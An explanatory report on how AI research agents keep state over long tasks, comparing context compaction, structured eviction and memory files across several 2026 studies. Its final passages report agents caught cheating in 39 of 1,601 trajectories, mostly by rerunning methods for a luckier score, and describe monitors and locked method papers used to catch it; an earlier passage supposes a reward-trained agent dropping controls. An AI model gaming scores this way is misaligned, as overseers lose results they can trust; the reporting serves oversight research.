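Whether an agent works from its full history or from notes would not matter if every history fitted in the context window and the agent used all of it. Some argue that elaborate external memory may become unnecessary because windows keep growing, models use long inputs better than they did, and developers can train a model to manage its own context. Others argue that research depends on knowledge built up over a whole project, which no window or instruction file can supply.

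### Reasons to expect the problem to shrink

Better models have already made some workarounds obsolete. Anthropic built context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed them when Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need them. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost much less accuracy on inputs of up to a million tokens than most models in the same test.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents can need less structure than their designers expect. Agents running on Opus 4.6 did better without a prescribed workflow than with a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. This result comes from development logs, and the team did not confirm it at full scale.

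Training can improve the summaries as well. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes training coding agents through trial and error, with one reward for both the work and the summaries. If a summary omits something the agent needs later, the agent is more likely to fail and miss the reward. Agents trained this way wrote more detailed summaries and scored higher on two coding benchmarks without using a longer context.

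The gains did not consistently carry over to runs in a single window without compaction, so the training mostly made agents better at working from summaries. The training also needs a reward, which is easy to define for code that has tests. An interpretability agent trained on the score of its final explanation might learn to drop the controls and failed alternatives, because the score doesn't depend on them.

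Agents also usually work with less history than the advertised context window can hold. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems typically compact the history well before the window is full, because models get worse as the context grows.

### Goodfire on long-term memory

In October 2025, Goodfire called long-term memory "a crucial limitation for current agents". It found an `AGENTS.md` file inadequate because it wanted agents that could build up lasting context over a project, as a new employee would. The models in its examples included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the judgement is about an older generation of models.

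Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer and a co-author of that post, discussed Silico, the company's commercial interpretability agent, in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the agent's launch. Silico runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Balsam said it handles long-horizon work better than a general coding agent does, and described users leaving it to research a big question for "a day or two straight". He also said Goodfire was still working on keeping agents coherent over long tasks and on making those tasks cheaper.

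That is progress, if the description is accurate, but a research project can last much longer than a day or two. Balsam was also promoting a product. Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, says the agent "learns over time" but not how.

Silico's standard subscription covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly 65 to 130 over a three-month project. If each one produced a million tokens of history, the project would fill a million-token window 65 to 130 times. Even a window large enough for all of it wouldn't contain the conversations and intuitions that nobody wrote down.

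Tan and colleagues' search for SAE features used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, but it averaged only about nine requests per concept, which is too few to test long-term memory.

### 89 tasks in one session

One coding result looks like strong evidence that an agent can work indefinitely. In *Beyond Compaction*, Andrew Semenov and Svyatoslav Dorofeev ran a single GPT-5.4 session through all 89 programming and command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The session processed more than 80 million tokens, while the harness kept the context near 80,000.

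They used structured context eviction, which deletes old material according to labels that the agent adds as it works:

1. The agent marks a stretch of reading and searching as an exploration. When it finishes, it writes a short description of what it learned.
2. It marks a stretch of editing as an action and names the earlier explorations that the action relies on.
3. When the context exceeds its budget, a program removes material from the oldest finished action, because its effects are still in the files. It can remove an exploration only after it has removed every action that relied on it.
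4. The program deletes bulky outputs, such as search results, before smaller ones and stops as soon as the context fits. It never deletes the user's messages.

When the context fills up, the program deletes parts of the history rather than having a model summarise it, so this step can't introduce invented details. But the agent has to label its work correctly. If it forgets to name an exploration, the program may delete information the agent still needs.

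Semenov and Dorofeev compared the long session with the usual procedure, in which every task gets a new session:

| Benchmark | One long session | New session per task | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks | 68.25% | 68.40% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Lite, 50 tasks | 43.00% | 40.00% | 3 |
| Recovery-Bench | 66.80% | 69.75% | 3 |
| LongCLI-Bench | 20.00% | 20.00% | 3 |

They found no measurable loss of accuracy, since the differences were within the variation between runs.

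The 80 million tokens probably include the same text many times, because the model rereads its context on every call. At 80,000 tokens per call, the session would have taken about 1,000 calls, or 11 per task. That is still a long run, close to the 900 calls estimated earlier for the 64-head circuit.

Raising the token budget above 120,000 increased costs sharply without changing accuracy, so a million-token window would have offered little benefit for these tasks. A budget of about 50,000 tokens cut costs by up to two thirds, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to explore the same code again.

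### Why separate tasks are a weak test of memory

The tasks in Terminal-Bench are independent, as Semenov and Dorofeev point out, so an agent can solve the last one without remembering any of the other 88. Sessions that started afresh for each task, with no memory of earlier ones, scored just as well. The experiment therefore shows that a long history need not impair performance on new tasks, but not whether the agent would have remembered an early finding when it needed one.

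In an interpretability investigation, late steps depend on early results. Suppose an agent has measured 64 heads, and each result has a 95% chance of still being available and correct at the end. If 64 separate tasks each needed one of those results, about 5% of the tasks would fail for lack of it. But the chance that all 64 results are available for a final account of the circuit is

0.95^64 ≈ 4%

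Even with a 99% chance of keeping each result, the chance of keeping them all is only 53%. The real risk may be smaller, because an account of a circuit can still hold with a few results missing, and results are often lost in clusters. Still, a small chance of losing each result matters much more when one conclusion depends on many of them.

The eviction rules also suit coding better than interpretability. A patching run changes no files, so an agent would label it an exploration. The rules can record that an action relies on an exploration, but not that one exploration relies on another. In the "Mary and John" circuit, an agent would use the first measurements to choose which heads to remove before measuring the others again. The program could delete those measurements while the agent still needed them, unless the agent had saved its choice of heads to a file and labelled that step an action.

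Semenov and Dorofeev tested the agent on tasks that build on each other, with one sequence of three or four tasks in each of three codebases. They ran each sequence once with eviction and once with compaction. In the Linux kernel, for example, the agent first had to add a system call that summarises a process, then make the call's output available as a file for each process.

In the compaction run, the harness summarised the history between those two tasks. The summary explained what the system call did but omitted code details that the agent needed to connect the file to the system call, so the agent had to explore the code again before it could finish. In the eviction run, those details were still in the context, but the agent later got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator, and a person had to help. Each method was run only once, so this is only an illustration.

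### How Anthropic's automated researchers kept their state

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which agents worked for days on alignment research. The agents mostly trained other models, so these were not interpretability investigations, although one method in the April study used a probe on a model's internal states.

In the April study, Wen and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The agents worked over five days for a total of 800 hours, or about 89 hours each. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, but posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded copies of its code to shared storage. The forum and storage were outside the workspaces so that an agent couldn't delete the records by accident.

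Wen and colleagues tried three ways of giving agents access to the shared findings: a database they could search by keyword, a remote search tool, and a full copy they could browse in their own workspace. The local copy worked best because agents came across relevant findings they would not have known to search for. Browsing could also help an agent find a forgotten alternative, such as the copying hypothesis, which it has no reason to look up. The comparison comes from development runs, and Wen and colleagues do not explain how each agent dealt with its own context limit.

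In their August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if their scores levelled off. In further runs, 12 agents worked for a week on each of two larger target models.

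Every attempt in the main experiment began in a fresh session. The agent got its record of past attempts and their scores from a memory file "rather than a growing context window". The agents also shared a literature survey, a forum with code snapshots and a leaderboard.

Chen and colleagues had a recent model and plenty of computing time, but still chose short sessions and a memory file. That doesn't prove that the agents needed them. The team tested the system without the forum, the literature survey or internet access, but left the memory file in place. On sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it, though each condition had only one run.

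The task also made the file unusually easy to write. The agents tested roughly 150 methods per problem, and a separate evaluator scored each one. At 100 tokens per method, a full list would take only 15,000 tokens. An interpretability agent that has ruled out an explanation of an attention head needs to record the prompts, the control and what else it left intact, and no evaluator supplies a score that summarizes these.

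*Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (MIT CSAIL, 2026) describes a similar design, in which a series of agents does computer systems research. Each agent saves its code, scores and logs to an archive and writes a digest for the next one. The digest covers what the agent tried, what failed and why, and what to try next. Such a digest is closer to what an interpretability project needs than a list of scores.

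### What a larger window does not change

Even if a window could hold a whole investigation, rereading the history would be expensive. With the symbols used earlier, the total number of tokens the agent reads over n calls is

R = n·s + (t + r) · n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of n, so an investigation twice as long costs about four times as much. With the same assumed lengths (s = 10,000, t = 8,000, r = 1,000), the 900 calls for the 64-head circuit would need a hypothetical context window that could hold 8.1 million tokens. Because each call rereads the earlier text, the agent would read 3.65 billion tokens in total. At the Claude Opus 4.5 prices given earlier, that would cost about $1,860, even with nearly all of the text billed at the reduced rate for stored tokens.

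With the context capped at 80,000 tokens, the same calls would cost between about $70 and $360. The range is wide because deleting old text can make the stored computation unusable, and the agent then pays full price for its context. The estimate excludes the cost of any measurements the agent has to repeat. In Semenov and Dorofeev's tests, the cap reduced costs by 20% to 70%.

Cheaper tokens would narrow this gap. But neither cheaper tokens nor a larger context window would protect an investigation from a crash, because the loaded target model and any unsaved activations are outside that window.

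Several agents working at once also need a way to share results, because each has its own window. A larger window helps, since an agent can read more of what the others found. But someone still has to decide what each agent should publish, and in what form. If two sub-agents use the same prompts but leave the name of the prompt file out of their reports, a lead agent will still miss the overlap, even with room for a hundred reports.

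Even if an agent could remember every measurement, people outside the investigation would still need a record they could check. Goodfire described human checking as the main bottleneck when agents run many experiments, and Balsam said that Silico's users can trace a result back to the code that produced it.

Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before training began. The harness then locked the paper, so the agent couldn't change its reasoning to fit the result. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. An interpretability agent could likewise lock its hypothesis, and the result that would count against it, before running a patching experiment.

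After the runs, a language model checked all 1,601 trajectories for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In most of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The trajectories were too long for the model to read at once, so it read them in parts.
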